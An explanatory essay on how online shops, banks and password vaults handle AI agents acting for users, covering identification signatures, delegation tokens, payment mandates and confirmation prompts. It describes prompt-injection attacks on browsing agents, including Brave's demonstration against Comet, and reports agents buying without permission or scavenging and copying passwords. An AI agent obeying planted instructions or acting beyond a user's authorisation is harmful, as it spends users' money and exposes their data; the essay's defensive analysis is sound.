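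The post also defends Comet's use of Chrome's name. Many sites give unfamiliar browsers a worse page or switch off some features, so browser makers borrow other browsers' names. Chrome's own identification line includes "Mozilla" and "Safari", and a smaller browser called Vivaldi mostly identifies itself as Chrome. A borrowed name is therefore poor evidence of bad intent, but it prevents Amazon from telling that an agent is shopping. That matters more to a shop than which browser a customer uses.

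An ordinary browser places an order when the user clicks, while in Comet a model on Perplexity's servers chooses what to click. Amazon's lawyer told the appeals court that the shopping would stop if someone cut the connection to Perplexity, so the user can't be acting alone. The blog post replies that Perplexity could put a smaller model on the user's laptop, and that Amazon would be no happier. This is a good reply, but the post concedes that an agent's maker could send the browser commands that the user never asked for. An agent is like a browser only to the extent that its actions follow from the user's instructions, which the service can't see.

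Pattison and colleagues point out that the law allows people to use ad blockers even though sites lose revenue. This precedent is fairly good evidence that a site has no right to have people see its pages as designed. However, an ad blocker only changes what appears on the user's screen, while an agent can also send the site orders, reviews and changes of address. The precedent therefore gives more support to an agent that compares kettles than to one that buys them. The freedom to use an ad blocker has also never obliged a site to serve the people who use one, and many sites detect ad blockers and ask visitors to turn them off.

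The comparison with a human assistant fits delegation best. Executives have long had assistants who book and buy for them, but according to the blog post, most people can't afford one. Refusing agents would deny everyone else a convenience that wealthy people already have. However, services that tolerate human assistants rely partly on the fact that an assistant has a job and a reputation to lose and can place only so many orders in a day.

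### Why exclude a friend but admit a program?

Services often forbid customers to share their accounts with other people. Most of us would accept that a film-streaming company may stop a subscriber from lending a password to a friend. If the company may exclude someone the subscriber has authorised, it seems that it may exclude a program too.

Pattison and colleagues answer that the friend gets something the friend would otherwise have had to pay for. They write that an AI agent gets no "private benefit" from the content and would never have become a customer, so the company loses no sale. This is persuasive for films, since the agent doesn't watch them for pleasure.

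The agent's maker may benefit, though. In its letter to Perplexity, Amazon (2025) said that Perplexity's terms give it broad rights to collect customers' passwords, payment methods and shopping histories. EFF says in its brief that passwords stay on the user's device, so Perplexity may not use all of these rights, but a shopping history alone is worth money. Pattison and colleagues can reply that a maker that collects data for itself goes beyond the delegation. But then the difference between a friend and an agent depends on how the maker behaves, which a service can't easily check.

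Their reason also fails where a service charges for each person who uses it. A company might buy accounting software for five employees. If one agent, working through one account, can do the work of all five, the seller loses four sales. Pattison and colleagues note that providers of business software have begun to block agents, and the risk of losing sales may be one reason.

Services also have reasons besides lost sales to forbid password sharing. A bank tells customers to keep their passwords to themselves because it needs to know who made a payment. It therefore has good reason to object when an accountant logs in as a client, even though the accountant isn't avoiding the cost of an account. The same reason applies to an agent that logs in with the client's password.

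The private-benefit argument works for a film or news subscription when the agent's maker keeps nothing, but not for business software priced per user or for a bank. Supporters might do better to stop contrasting agents with human helpers and argue that services should admit both when authorised. eBay already admits authorised human helpers through its multi-user accounts.

### Where an agent differs from its user

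An agent can make far more requests than its user would. Platforms have told Pattison and colleagues that an agent may generate 20 times as much traffic as a human user to answer one query. Suppose a user asks an agent to watch for a discount on a kettle, and the agent checks the price every minute. In 30 days it will visit the page 43,200 times. The user is entitled to make each of these visits, but the retailer set no limit because it assumed that people would get bored of checking.

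The natural reply is to cap visits for every account. This treats agents and people alike, so the retailer doesn't have to tell them apart. A cap is less effective when many agents act at once. If 10,000 buyers' agents each send the same small seller one low offer, none exceeds a limit, but the seller can't answer them all.

The harder problem is that an agent can stop acting for its user altogether. In a prompt injection attack, someone plants text in content that the agent reads, and the agent follows it as if it came from the user. This works because current models don't reliably separate their instructions from the material they are working on. Educated Guesswork gives the example of a hotel owner who hides instructions in a photograph on a booking site so that visiting agents choose that hotel. Brave, another browser company, demonstrated an attack on Comet in which a user asked for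 a summary of a Reddit page and the attacker gained access to the user's Perplexity account and obtained email from their Gmail.

If someone else takes control of an agent, it no longer exercises its user's entitlement, so the argument from delegation doesn't protect it. But the service still sees the same account and browser. Defenders reply that ordinary browsers have security flaws too, and shops don't ban them. According to the blog post, the danger to Amazon's customers is no worse than that of a serious browser flaw, although criminals might find prompt injection worth using for small thefts if it became cheap. Some of the text planted to hijack agents would also appear on Amazon's own product pages, where Amazon is well placed to look for it.

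Under the test that Pattison and colleagues propose, a demonstration like Brave's would count as evidence of a concrete risk. It would justify restricting actions that an attacker could exploit, such as sending goods to a new address, but would hardly justify stopping an agent from reading prices while signed out.

Another difficulty is that using an agent can take away a user's anonymity. A person can look at kettles without telling the retailer who they are, but not if they use an agent that has to name the person who authorised it. Pattison and colleagues suggest that where the user could have browsed anonymously, the agent should by default identify itself only "as authorized", without naming anyone. Bandara and colleagues similarly allow an agent to describe its user as anonymous.

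This protects the user's name, but the agent still has to reveal that it is an agent, which the user's ordinary browser never has to do. Somebody, probably the agent's maker, also has to vouch for the authorisation and would then know which sites the user visits. If agents identify themselves before services have accepted any limit on refusals, they become easier to block. Amazon's terms already put agents in that position, so an agent's maker has little reason to have it identify itself first.

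### Strict and qualified neutrality

Treating agents as users can mean two different policies. One is strict neutrality, under which the service never tries to detect agents and applies the same rules to every visit. Educated Guesswork comes close to this when it calls agentic browsing just another browser feature. The policy protects anonymity, and the service never turns away a person it has mistaken for an agent. But any precaution against agents also applies to everybody else. If agents often pay false invoices and people rarely do, the bank can delay agents' payments only by delaying everyone's.

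Pattison and colleagues defend qualified neutrality, under which a service may detect agents but may treat them differently only to prevent a harm that it can show. Zhang and Xu give an economic reason for such a compromise. If services can exclude agents at will, users and developers will put less effort into making agents work well on a given site, because the site may later shut them out. If users have an unconditional right to send agents, developers will spend too little on safety, because part of the harm falls on other people. They would protect only agents that meet checkable requirements, such as limits on requests and a way for the user to withdraw permission. Their simulations illustrate this reasoning but don't measure any real dispute.

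Qualified neutrality seems the more defensible policy for services that move money, but how well it works depends heavily on who decides whether a harm has been shown. The service holds most of the evidence and may profit from a refusal. If it makes that decision itself, it can keep refusing agents much as before and cite security as the reason. Publishing the evidence would make that harder. A bank that delays agents' payments to new recipients, such as a $400 payment to an electricity company, could publish how often these payments had gone wrong and end the delay once agents made no more mistakes than its customers do.

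## The view that agents should be admitted if they identify themselves

A bank can't measure how often agents' payments go wrong unless it knows which payments came from agents, and often it doesn't. Retailers have a similar problem. An honest shopping agent and a program that tries stolen passwords may both reach a retailer as an automated browser on a rented computer. If the retailer can't tell them apart, it has to apply one rule to both, and it will probably choose a rule meant to stop the thief.

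On this view, most disputes about agents start because services cannot tell who operates the agent making a request. If operators could prove which requests were theirs, a retailer could admit one company's agent, slow down another's and refuse only those that had caused trouble. Amazon's complaint that Muse does not identify itself would no longer apply.

Both services and agent makers have asked for a standard way for agents to identify themselves. In July 2025, engineers met in Madrid to discuss developing one through the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical rules. According to the minutes (IETF, 2025), the BBC reported that bots made 23 percent of the requests to its main site, even with robots.txt rules in place, and that few of them published their network addresses. Vercel was verifying more than 100 bots using several methods. OpenAI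 wanted to identify its agents so that sites could let them in, and Google wanted to stop other companies' bots from damaging its crawler's reputation. When the chairs asked whether the IETF was the right place for the work, 120 people said yes and one said no.

### How Web Bot Auth works

This work produced Web Bot Auth, a method in which an agent signs each request it sends. Meunier of Cloudflare and Major of Google set out the details in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (2026). The method uses a key pair, which is two long, mathematically linked numbers. The operator keeps the private key secret and uses it to make signatures. Anyone can use the public key to check a signature, but not to make one.

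Suppose a made-up company called Errand runs a cloud agent, and the user asks it to buy the $60 kettle.

1. Errand creates a key pair and publishes the public key in a key directory, a small file at a fixed path on its own website.
2. When the agent opens the kettle's page, it adds three lines to the request. One gives the address of Errand's directory. Another lists the parts of the request that the signature covers, the key that made it, and the times at which the agent made it and it expires. The last contains the signature.
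3. The retailer, or an intermediary working for it, fetches Errand's directory unless it already has a recent copy, and finds the key.
4. It checks the signature against the request that actually arrived. The check fails if the signature has expired or somebody has altered a signed part.
5. If the check succeeds, the retailer applies whatever rule it has for Errand.

An impostor can copy Errand's name and even the address of its directory, but can't produce a signature that fits the key published there.

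The signature has to cover the name of the site the agent is visiting, so the bank would reject a signature made for the retailer. Meunier and Major recommend that it expire within 24 hours. If the agent signs only this minimum, anyone who gets hold of a copy can attach it to any other request to the same site until it expires. The agent can prevent this by also signing the page's path and the request type. To protect the contents of a form, it has to compute a digest (a short code derived from the contents) and sign that too.

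Meunier and Major leave the digest optional because most automated traffic only reads pages. That default suits crawlers better than shopping agents. The kettle order form contains the quantity and the delivery address, and a careful retailer would refuse the order if they were unsigned. The protocol lets the retailer ask for a new signature.

Some engineers want stronger protection against copying. Patton (2025), who works at Cloudflare, wrote to another IETF group that the mechanism might be insufficient for this use, and proposed tying each signature to the encrypted connection that carries it. A copied signature would then fail on any other connection. The current draft doesn't include this, because Meunier and Major want signatures to remain valid when requests pass through intermediaries. The draft also offers no quick remedy for a stolen private key. Errand would have to delete the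 matching public key from its directory and wait for services to refresh their copies, which in the draft's sample directory could take a day.

### Who signs and who checks

The IETF formed a working group in October 2025. Under its charter, given in the IETF's *WG Action* (2025), the group planned to send the finished specifications for approval in April 2026 and a guide for operators in August. The group is running late, and published Meunier and Major's text as its own draft only on 1 September 2026. That draft expires in March 2027 unless the group replaces or approves it.

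Companies have started signing and checking requests anyway. OpenAI signs the requests of its cloud browser. Google signs some of Google-Agent's requests, according to its page *Authenticate requests with Web Bot Auth (experimental)*. Google added the page to its documentation on 4 May 2026, according to its *Changelog*. Cloudflare, Vercel and Shopify check signatures. StudioMeyer, a web agency, also lists Akamai and Amazon's browser for agents as supporters.

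Google signs only some Google-Agent requests, so a site can't assume that an unsigned one is fake. Meunier and Major say more generally that a missing signature isn't evidence that a visitor is automated, human or hiding something.

The method works poorly for agents that run in the user's own browser. If every copy of a browser extension contained its maker's private key, anybody could extract the key and sign as the maker. If each copy had its own key, the key would identify the user. The maker could instead sign every request on its own servers, but it would then learn which pages the user visits. At the Madrid meeting, one of the chairs, David Schinazi, said agents running on laptops were outside the group's initial plans. The final charter covers AI agents that act for end users and doesn't mention where they run.

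### What a signature leaves open

A valid signature shows that somebody with Errand's key signed the request, but not which customer sent the agent or what that customer allowed. A thief with a customer's stolen password could sign up with Errand, and the resulting orders would carry valid signatures. An agent compromised by a prompt injection also keeps signing whatever it sends.

The charter also excludes any shared vocabulary for describing a bot's purpose, although the BBC wanted to know whether a bot was collecting training data or answering somebody's question. A related IETF draft proposes a "Signature Agent Card", on which an operator states its agent's purpose and how many requests to expect, but the site would still have to trust that this information is accurate.

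A signature also cannot keep out a determined operator. If the retailer bans Errand, Errand can register another domain and start again. Meunier and Major accept this because they designed the protocol for honest operators who want sites to recognise them.

### Proof of what the user allowed

An agent can prove its authority only with something that comes from the user. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes extending OpenID Connect, the system behind many "sign in with Google" buttons. The agent would present one token that identifies the user, one that identifies the agent, and a delegation token that links the two and sets out what the agent may do.

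Kim and Kim (2026) built a website that works on a similar principle, described in *Access Controlled Website Interaction for Agentic AI with Delegated Critical Tasks*. The user tells a separate authorisation server how far to trust an agent, and the server creates a temporary key, which it issues to that agent only once. In their example, a highly trusted agent can work for two hours before it has to authenticate again, and an agent with low trust can work for five minutes.

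To log in without the user's password, the agent combines the key with a random number that the website displays. The website fetches the same key from the server, does the same calculation and compares the results. From then on it rejects any request for data outside the limits the user has set there.

If a bank used such a scheme for the electricity bill, a hijacked agent could not pay a stranger or change the postal address, but it could still pay the electricity company the wrong amount. The bank would first have to build a page where users set these limits. Kim and Kim report that online shops have no standard way to let a customer delegate a purchase.

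Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, announced with Cloudflare in October 2025, applies to shops. It uses the same kind of signature as Web Bot Auth and adds a label showing whether the agent is browsing or paying. The agent can also send payment details and signed information that helps the merchant recognise the customer. The kettle retailer would therefore learn much more than from Errand's signature alone, but only about agents that Visa has approved. Kim and Kim similarly criticise Mastercard's Agent Pay for working only within Mastercard's own payment system.

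### Good standing without a name

A shop may not need to know who operates an agent if it can be sure that somebody has checked the operator. In *Anonymous Bot Authentication*, Rescorla and Barnes (2026) propose using anonymous credentials to provide this assurance.

The operator first registers with an "anchor", an organisation that vets operators under a published policy. The policy might require operators to be registered companies or to pay $100. The anchor then issues an endorsement. On its first visit to a shop, the agent sends a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that it has a valid endorsement without revealing which one. The shop then gives the agent a credential for a limited number of requests. The proof also contains a code that stays the same for that endorsement, shop and period, so the agent can't use up one credential and get another before the period ends.

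The shop learns which anchor vouched for the visitor but not which operator sent it. If Amazon relied on such credentials alone, it couldn't refuse Muse while admitting a rival agent with the same anchor. To ban a single agent that behaved badly, it would have to stop accepting that agent's anchor, which would also shut out honest agents, or use other evidence such as network addresses and browser fingerprints.

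Rescorla and Barnes chose this trade-off deliberately. They say their system can't support lists of approved or banned agents, and concede that it could make credential stuffing harder to detect. They also warn that the design is at an early stage and that nobody has analysed its security in depth.

Anonymous credentials seem well suited to an agent that compares kettle prices while signed out. They are less useful at the checkout, where the customer has to sign in anyway, and a bank is very unlikely to let an agent make payments if it can't tell that agent apart from others.

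### Rules that an agent can read

An agent that identifies itself still needs to know what a site allows. *Permission Manifests for Web Agents* (Marro, Chan and colleagues, January 2026) proposes that sites publish a file named agent-permissions.json. This file covers what an agent may do on a page, whereas robots.txt covers which pages a bot may open.

One of their sample rules lets an agent click a "Post" button at most ten times an hour. It specifies the action, the button, that the action is allowed, and the limit, written as 10 requests in 3,600 seconds. The kettle retailer could let agents search freely but attach a condition called "human_in_the_loop" to its "Place order" button, so that an agent would need a person's confirmation before clicking it.

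A site can also write guidelines in ordinary English for things that no single button controls. In one example, an agent that opens an account has to add "_bot" to its username. Finally, the file can direct agents to an API, which Marro and colleagues think agents should nearly always use instead of clicking through pages.

The program that drives the agent's browser can enforce the rules about buttons by checking the file before each click. Marro and colleagues wrote a Python library for this and a tool that produces the file from instructions such as "don't let agents register an account". The English guidelines are less reliable because a model has to interpret them. A hostile site could also use them for prompt injection, so Marro and colleagues advise agents to treat the file as untrusted text.

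All of this depends on agents complying voluntarily. The retailer can't force an agent to read the file or tell whether a person confirmed an order. Marro and colleagues expect many agent makers to comply because compliant agents should meet fewer blocks and CAPTCHAs. They note that the big search engines have mostly obeyed robots.txt, but acknowledge that scrapers often ignore it.

The argument by Marro and colleagues would be stronger if agents also signed their requests, because a shop can reward an agent for following the rules only if it can recognise that agent the next time. The file containing a shop's rules doesn't protect agents from unreasonable ones, since a shop could use it to forbid everything. Marro and colleagues expect little interest from sites funded by advertising.

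### Admission to Shopify's stores

Shopify has gone further than most companies in making access depend on identification. In July 2025, its rules for agents were still mainly prohibitions. Digiday's *Shopify has quietly set boundaries for ‘buy-for-me’ AI bots on merchant sites* reported a new line in stores' robots.txt files prohibiting agents from completing a payment without a final review.

On 7 May, Shopify announced tighter limits on how many requests bots could make to its stores, in *Bots and agents should identify themselves via Web Bot Auth* (2026). The limits took effect on 30 May and are strictest for bots that don't sign their requests. Real buyers have no fixed limit per minute, according to Shopify's documentation.

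Agents can also use a set of commands that Shopify provides for shopping. Shopify's *Auth and rate limiting* divides these agents into three tiers.

| How the agent identifies itself | Search and fill a cart | Start a checkout | Complete the purchase | Look up orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | Yes | No | No | No |
| Signed requests | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Token issued through Shopify | Yes | Yes | If the token allows it | Only orders the agent placed, if the token allows it |

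An anonymous agent could put a kettle in a cart, and an agent that signs its requests could proceed to checkout. Before the agent can pay, its maker must register with Shopify and get permission. Individual stores also require the buyer to approve the payment, as Standards Manual does in its *Agent Instructions*.

This arrangement seems sensible, since Shopify asks for more proof as the possible damage grows and publishes the terms in advance. But an agent with a token also has to send the store the buyer's network address with almost every command. The store would see that address anyway if the buyer visited its site directly, but a cloud agent could otherwise have hidden it.

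The limits may also be tight for a popular agent. By default, a registered program may send five requests a second to Shopify's shared product catalogue. If each user had it check one price a minute, 300 users would use up the allowance. Shopify invites developers who need more to get in touch, so large developers will probably negotiate their own terms.

Shopify's system has not always worked smoothly. The operator of a small crawler called PurveyorsBot described one failure in a forum post, *Third-party Web Bot Auth crawler receives immediate 429s from OCI*. (A 429 is the reply a site sends to a visitor that has made too many requests.) Shopify's stores turned the crawler away at once when it ran on Oracle's cloud, but it completed all 28 of its Shopify tasks from a home connection with the same identity and signing key. The operator had checked that the signature was valid but couldn't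 tell whether Shopify had recognised it. Access apparently still depended on the network address, which signatures were supposed to make less important.

*403 Forbidden or 429 Rate Limited in Shopify*, a note by PowerMapper, which makes website-testing tools, reports that from late July 2026 Shopify's defences also blocked accessibility scanners and human customers using VPNs (services that hide a visitor's network address).

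Shopify also gives merchants ready-made signatures for tools that scan the merchants' stores. These signatures last up to three months, according to Lumar, which makes one such tool. Meunier and Major advise against copying long-lived signatures into other companies' tools, because anyone who obtains a copy can use it until it expires.

### Fast lanes and gatekeepers

Some of the sharpest criticism has come from within the IETF. When the working group met in November 2025, so many people questioned its purpose that the chairs set aside the detailed proposals and went back to discussing what problem they were solving. According to the minutes (IETF, 2025), Daniel Gillmor expected bots and sites to keep trying to outwit each other regardless, so the main effect of Web Bot Auth would be a "fast lane for well-resourced providers".

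Earlier in the meeting, Meunier had said that he and his colleagues also wanted bots to have fair access to the internet. The protocol itself is open to small operators, who need a domain and a file but nobody's approval. Shopify tells operators that they don't have to enrol with Cloudflare. Signing is also cheaper than buying a dedicated block of network addresses, which is another way to make a bot recognisable to sites.

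This is a good answer to the worry about who can sign, but it leaves open which signatures services will accept. A small retailer won't investigate Errand. It will accept its intermediary's default setting, so a few intermediaries will in effect decide which agents can shop. Mark Nottingham of Cloudflare, who had presented the original case for the work, acknowledged at the same IETF meeting that reputations would build up over time and that this carried a risk of centralisation. The charter commits the group to avoiding "architectural bottlenecks", but it also excludes reputation from the group's work, which leaves the group little control over a bottleneck created by reputation.

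An open-source project can't share one private key among all the people who run its agent on their own laptops. Each user needs a personal key pair and a web address to publish the public key, or their agent goes unsigned and faces the strictest limits. Delegation tokens could help. If a bank has a token from its own customer authorizing a $400 payment, it has less reason to care whether the agent's maker is well known.

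Personal keys would also make users traceable. Errand's customers all share one key, so it doesn't single out any of them, and Meunier and Major recommend keys that represent a company or a role for this reason. But someone who runs an agent under their own domain shows every shop the same identifier, and the shops could compare records. Meunier and Major say that anyone who doesn't want their agent to identify itself should use a different protocol. Anonymous credentials might become that protocol. The agenda for the group's July 2026 meeting gave the two proposals 40 minutes each (IETF, 2026).

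The remaining objection is that an agent that identifies itself is easier to block. Gillmor gave the example of Consumer Reports, an American organisation that tests products for buyers, which might use a bot to check what prices a shop shows to anonymous visitors. A shop that recognised the bot could refuse it or show it different prices. Samuel Schlesinger, another participant, found the example very compelling.

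As more honest agents sign, sites have better reason to be strict with those that don't, as Shopify already is. Supporters can reply that signing is voluntary, but the price checker would have to choose between strict limits and identifying itself.

Whether a shopping agent identifies itself depends on what the shop offers in return. An agent that signs its requests to Shopify gets higher limits and access to the checkout. Amazon, in its terms, promises Muse nothing for identifying itself. Amazon could change that by publishing a list of what identified agents may do in its store and promising not to refuse agents that keep to it.

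## The view that users should confirm consequential actions

Some people think that services should put less effort into judging agents and more into asking users to confirm what their agents do. Services would ask only about consequential actions, where a mistake would be expensive or hard to undo. Amazon could recognise an agent and approve of its maker, and the agent could still order ten kettles for a user who wanted one. Checking the agent's signature wouldn't reveal that mistake, but the user would spot it at once.

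On this view, an agent may search, compare prices, fill a cart and draft a payment without interruption, but the service asks the user for step-up confirmation before an order or payment goes through. The bank then doesn't have to decide whether to trust the agent, because the customer must approve the payment whether the agent misread the bill, followed a prompt injection or works for a thief with a stolen password. The bank doesn't even have to know that an agent is involved. If every payment to a new recipient needs approval, an agent working in the customer's own browser faces the same check as one that identifies itself by signing its requests.

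Agent makers already build in user approval for some actions. According to Google's *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse*, Gemini may have the user take over to finalise a payment, accept terms or open an account. It is also meant to get the user's approval before sending a message or submitting a form. But Google warns that Gemini might complete a purchase without permission, and holds the user responsible for Gemini's mistakes. A bank that left confirmation to Gemini would therefore be relying on the same software whose mistakes it wants to catch.

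The plan to let agents read freely needs an exception for sensitive data. An agent that reads a year of bank statements changes nothing in the account, but it could pass them to someone else without triggering a request to confirm a payment. Google lists opening a site with highly sensitive financial or health data among the actions that need confirmation. A bank could let agents see the current balance freely but ask the user to confirm before they download old statements.

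### How a bank can reach its customer

The simplest method of confirmation is for the bank's phone app to show a prompt that the customer approves with a fingerprint. An agent without access to the phone can't change what the customer sees there.

A passkey can do a similar job. It is a cryptographic key that a phone or computer stores for one website and uses only after the owner provides a fingerprint, face scan or PIN. This proves that somebody unlocked the device, but not that they knew what they were agreeing to. The payment details appear on a web page, and a hijacked agent that controls the browser may be able to show the electricity company's name above a payment to someone else. Approving a $400 payment on a separate phone is therefore safer than using a passkey on the laptop where the agent is working.

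European Union law requires banks to run such checks. The rules on strong customer authentication, which took effect in September 2019, require two of three kinds of proof: something the customer knows (a password), something they have (a phone) and something they are (a fingerprint). For an online payment, the approval must also be tied to one payee and one amount. The bank shows both to the customer, and the approval becomes invalid if either changes. An agent with approval to send €400 to the electricity company can't use it to send €4,000 or to pay anyone else.

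Under the same rules, a bank may skip the check for online payments of up to €30 each, but only until they add up to €100 or the customer has made five in a row. It may also skip the check for payments to recipients on a list the customer has approved, and for repeated payments of the same amount to the same recipient. The limits on repeated small payments are especially useful with agents, since a hijacked agent can make twenty small payments as easily as one large one.

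### The $400 bill as a signed mandate

The electricity company doesn't see what the customer approved in the bank's app. The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google announced in September 2025, gives the seller and the companies that handle the payment their own evidence of what the user has authorised, in signed digital records called mandates. The seller receives a checkout mandate showing what the user is buying, and the payment companies receive a payment mandate showing how the user is paying.

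Suppose the user pays the electricity bill with a debit card. (The initial version supports cards, and real-time bank transfers are on the roadmap, according to AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*.) If the user is available, the payment goes roughly as follows, adapting the steps in AP2's *Flow Examples*:

1. The agent asks the electricity company for the bill. The company returns a signed checkout for $400.
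2. The agent drafts the two mandates and passes them to a "trusted surface", such as an approval screen on the user's phone.
3. The screen shows the company's name and the amount. The user approves with a fingerprint, and the software behind the screen signs both mandates. Each contains a hash, or digest, of the signed checkout, which ties it to this bill.
4. The agent takes the payment mandate to the credential provider, which holds the user's card details. The provider checks it and issues a payment token.
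5. The agent sends the token and the checkout mandate to the electricity company. The company compares the mandate with the bill it signed and starts the payment.
6. The company's payment processor checks that the token belongs to this bill. Signed receipts go back to the agent and the credential provider.

If a hijacked agent swaps in another bill after step 3, the hash no longer matches and the payment fails. Fraud that begins earlier is harder to stop. If the agent found a fake bill in the user's email and took it to a fraudster's payment page, every signature would be valid, and the user would notice only by reading the name on the screen.

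Any party, including the bank, can still challenge the payment through 3DS2, which card issuers already use to check online purchases. The user then responds in the bank's app or on another trusted page. If the parties later disagree, the mandates and receipts are evidence of what the user approved and what each company saw. AP2's technical specification, *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, leaves dispute handling to others.

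### Approving a payment before it exists

A user who has to be present for every payment can't leave bills to an agent. AP2 therefore has a second mode, in which the user signs an "open" mandate with limits and the agent later completes it. AP2's *Payment Mandate* lists the available limits, including the allowed payee, a range for the amount, a total budget and conditions for reusing the mandate. For example, the user could authorise one payment a month, of between $50 and $450, to a particular electricity company.

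The open mandate contains the agent's public key, so a thief who copies the mandate can't use it without the agent's private key. The specification recommends the shortest expiry that lets the agent finish. It also forbids the agent from presenting another open mandate until the agent has received a rejection for the previous one, since the agent might otherwise buy the same thing twice. If the seller or the credential provider can't tell whether the payment meets the user's conditions, it can return an error that brings the user back to approve the actual bill.

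Signing in advance means fewer interruptions, but the user approves something less definite. If an electricity company overcharges by $40, the payment can still fall within the approved range. The method works better for regular bills, where the user knows the payee and roughly the amount, than for an instruction to book "a nice hotel".

Standards for agents' logins and payments are still being developed. In April 2026, the FIDO Alliance (2026), an industry group that promotes passkeys, announced work on them, starting from AP2 and Mastercard's Verifiable Intent system. Nishant Kaushik, the alliance's chief technology officer, says Verifiable Intent lets card issuers and shops check what a user approved without relying on a company's private logs.

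### When an agent asks a vault for a password

An agent needs a login before it can draft a payment, so the question of confirmation comes up at the password manager before it comes up at the bank. Releasing a password is a consequential action by almost any standard. The leading password manager companies mostly agree that the user should approve the release and that the AI model shouldn't see the password, but they differ on how long the approval lasts.

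1Password lets Claude attach a reason to its request, but treats everything in the request as an unverified claim and displays it as plain text, so that a hijacked agent can't imitate 1Password's own messages. It fills in a login only on a page that matches the website saved with that login, which protects against fake login pages. It also removes its buttons and suggestions from any tab the agent is controlling.

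Bitwarden's *Stop giving AI agents the keys to everything* describes the company's toolkit for developers, the Agent Access SDK. The user approves one login for one task, and the toolkit passes it to a separate program that the agent has started. This keeps the password out of the chat. But if the agent chooses which program to start, a hijacked agent could presumably choose one that prints the password. Bitwarden says the toolkit is at a very early stage and advises people to test it with sample data.

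Google's password manager asks less often. Once the user lets Gemini sign in to a site, the permission lasts until the user removes it.

| Vault and agent | Who approves | Does the model see the password? | How long access lasts | What the user can check later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1Password with Claude | The user, for each session | No | Until the task or session ends, with a limit of nine hours | Every release, in the item's usage history |
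| Bitwarden's Agent Access SDK | The user, for each request | Not by design | One task | Audit log planned |
| Google Password Manager with Gemini | The user, once for each site | No | Until the user withdraws permission | Sites Gemini visited, marked in Chrome's history |

These policies apply to particular products, and a company may have more than one policy. 1Password now also connects to other agents, including Meta's Muse, and tells customers that how often it asks "may vary by integration". Bitwarden also offers a server that lets an AI assistant itself retrieve passwords and one-time codes. In *How Bitwarden helps secure Agentic AI access to your credentials*, Babcock (2026) strongly recommends using the server with a model running on the user's own equipment, presumably because the model may see what it retrieves.

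A password vault has less reason than a shop to refuse agents. The passwords belong to the user, and the vault exists only to keep them safe and release them on request. Refusing every agent may also make the user less safe. 1Password (2026) calls handing over a password "a common shortcut" and warns that the agent may save a copy. Bitwarden's *Shadow AI agents are already in your organization* reports that agents search files and old chats for logins when they need one. Both companies sell an alternative to these practices, but the risk they describe is plausible.

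A password vault should normally pass the request to the user, show which program made it and which site the login is for, release only that login, and keep a record the user can read. It should also tell the user how little the approval controls. 1Password says its guarantees don't cover what the agent does after signing in, and only the bank can ask the user to confirm a payment.

### Do people read what they approve?

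All these designs assume that the user reads the prompt, which older research on computer warnings gives reason to doubt. *Android Permissions* (Felt, Ha and colleagues, 2012) found that only 17 percent of people paid attention to the list of permissions when installing an app. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) found that Chrome users continued past 70 percent of warnings about insecure connections, compared with a third for Firefox users. The two browsers' users may have differed in other ways, but the gap suggests that a warning's design affects how often people ignore it.

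Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 percent of the permission prompts in Claude Code, a tool in which Claude writes software and runs commands on the user's computer. Most of these commands are probably safe, and an attentive person would approve those too, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. But about 62 percent of users have either switched the prompts off at some point or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer.

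Anthropic also ran an experiment in which 1,053 professional testers, hired through a research company, did coding work in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what was being measured. Partway through each session, the text of one prompt changed to show a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent among those who saw the command early in a session and about 5 percent among those who had already answered 50 or more prompts.

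An automated checker blocked 89 percent of the same commands. It blocked 800 that a tester had approved, while testers blocked only six that it had allowed. Anthropic has since replaced prompts with the checker as the default for most of its customers, though it still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves.

Anthropic sells agents that work for hours without supervision, so it has a commercial interest in this result. The testers had little at stake because they weren't working on their own projects. A prompt to send $400 to a named company is easier to understand than a line of code, and it concerns the user's own money. People would probably judge such prompts better, but the experiment can't show how much better. Even the testers who had seen few prompts approved about five out of six dangerous commands, so asking less often would not be enough.

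More encouragingly, users reject Claude's plan for a whole task 39 percent of the time. Some of those rejections must reflect taste rather than caught mistakes, but they show that people do consider a question about what they want done. A bank could therefore ask "Pay $400 to Northern Electric, which you have never paid before?" instead of "Allow this action?" so that the customer has something to judge.

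### Working out when to ask

A question is worth asking if it prevents more loss than it costs in time and attention. As a formula, the service should ask when

*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*

where *p* is the chance that the action is wrong, *d* is the chance that the user notices when asked, *L* is the loss that the user couldn't recover, and *c* is the cost of the interruption.

The numbers below are illustrative. They are based on the assumptions that users notice half of the mistakes they are asked to confirm and that each interruption costs them 25 cents, or about 45 seconds of time worth $20 an hour.

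| Action | Chance of a mistake | Loss the user can't recover | Average saving from asking | Ask? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buy a $60 kettle that the user can return | 2% | $6 | $0.06 | No |
| Pay $400 to a new recipient | 1% | $320 | $1.60 | Yes |
| Pay $400 to the usual electricity company | 0.1% | $320 | $0.16 | No |
| Change the postal address at the bank | 0.2% | $2,000 | $2.00 | Yes |

A threshold based only on price would treat both $400 payments alike, although the second goes to a company the user has paid before. It would also miss the change of address, which costs nothing but could let a thief receive a new bank card.

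The answers depend heavily on whether people read the prompts. If users noticed only 13.6 percent of mistakes, as Anthropic's testers did, asking about the new recipient would save 44 cents and still be worthwhile. At 5 percent it would save 16 cents, less than the interruption costs. The bank would then need a different protection, such as holding the money for a day so the customer could cancel. If that cut the unrecoverable loss from $320 to $40, the average loss without any question would fall from $3.20 to 40 cents. But the delay would be a poor choice for a bill due tomorrow.

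Unnecessary questions also do harm that the formula leaves out, because they make users less attentive to the important ones. If many prompts about kettles lowered the user's attention from 17 percent to 5 percent, the question about the new recipient would save about 38 cents less.

The chance of a mistake isn't fixed either, since an attacker who knows the threshold will stay just below it. Running totals, like those in the European rules, limit how much such an attacker can take. The bank can estimate the chance of fraud better than the customer can, but the customer knows how annoying an interruption is. The bank could reasonably set a minimum level of checking and let customers ask for more.

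### Too many prompts, or prompts in the wrong place

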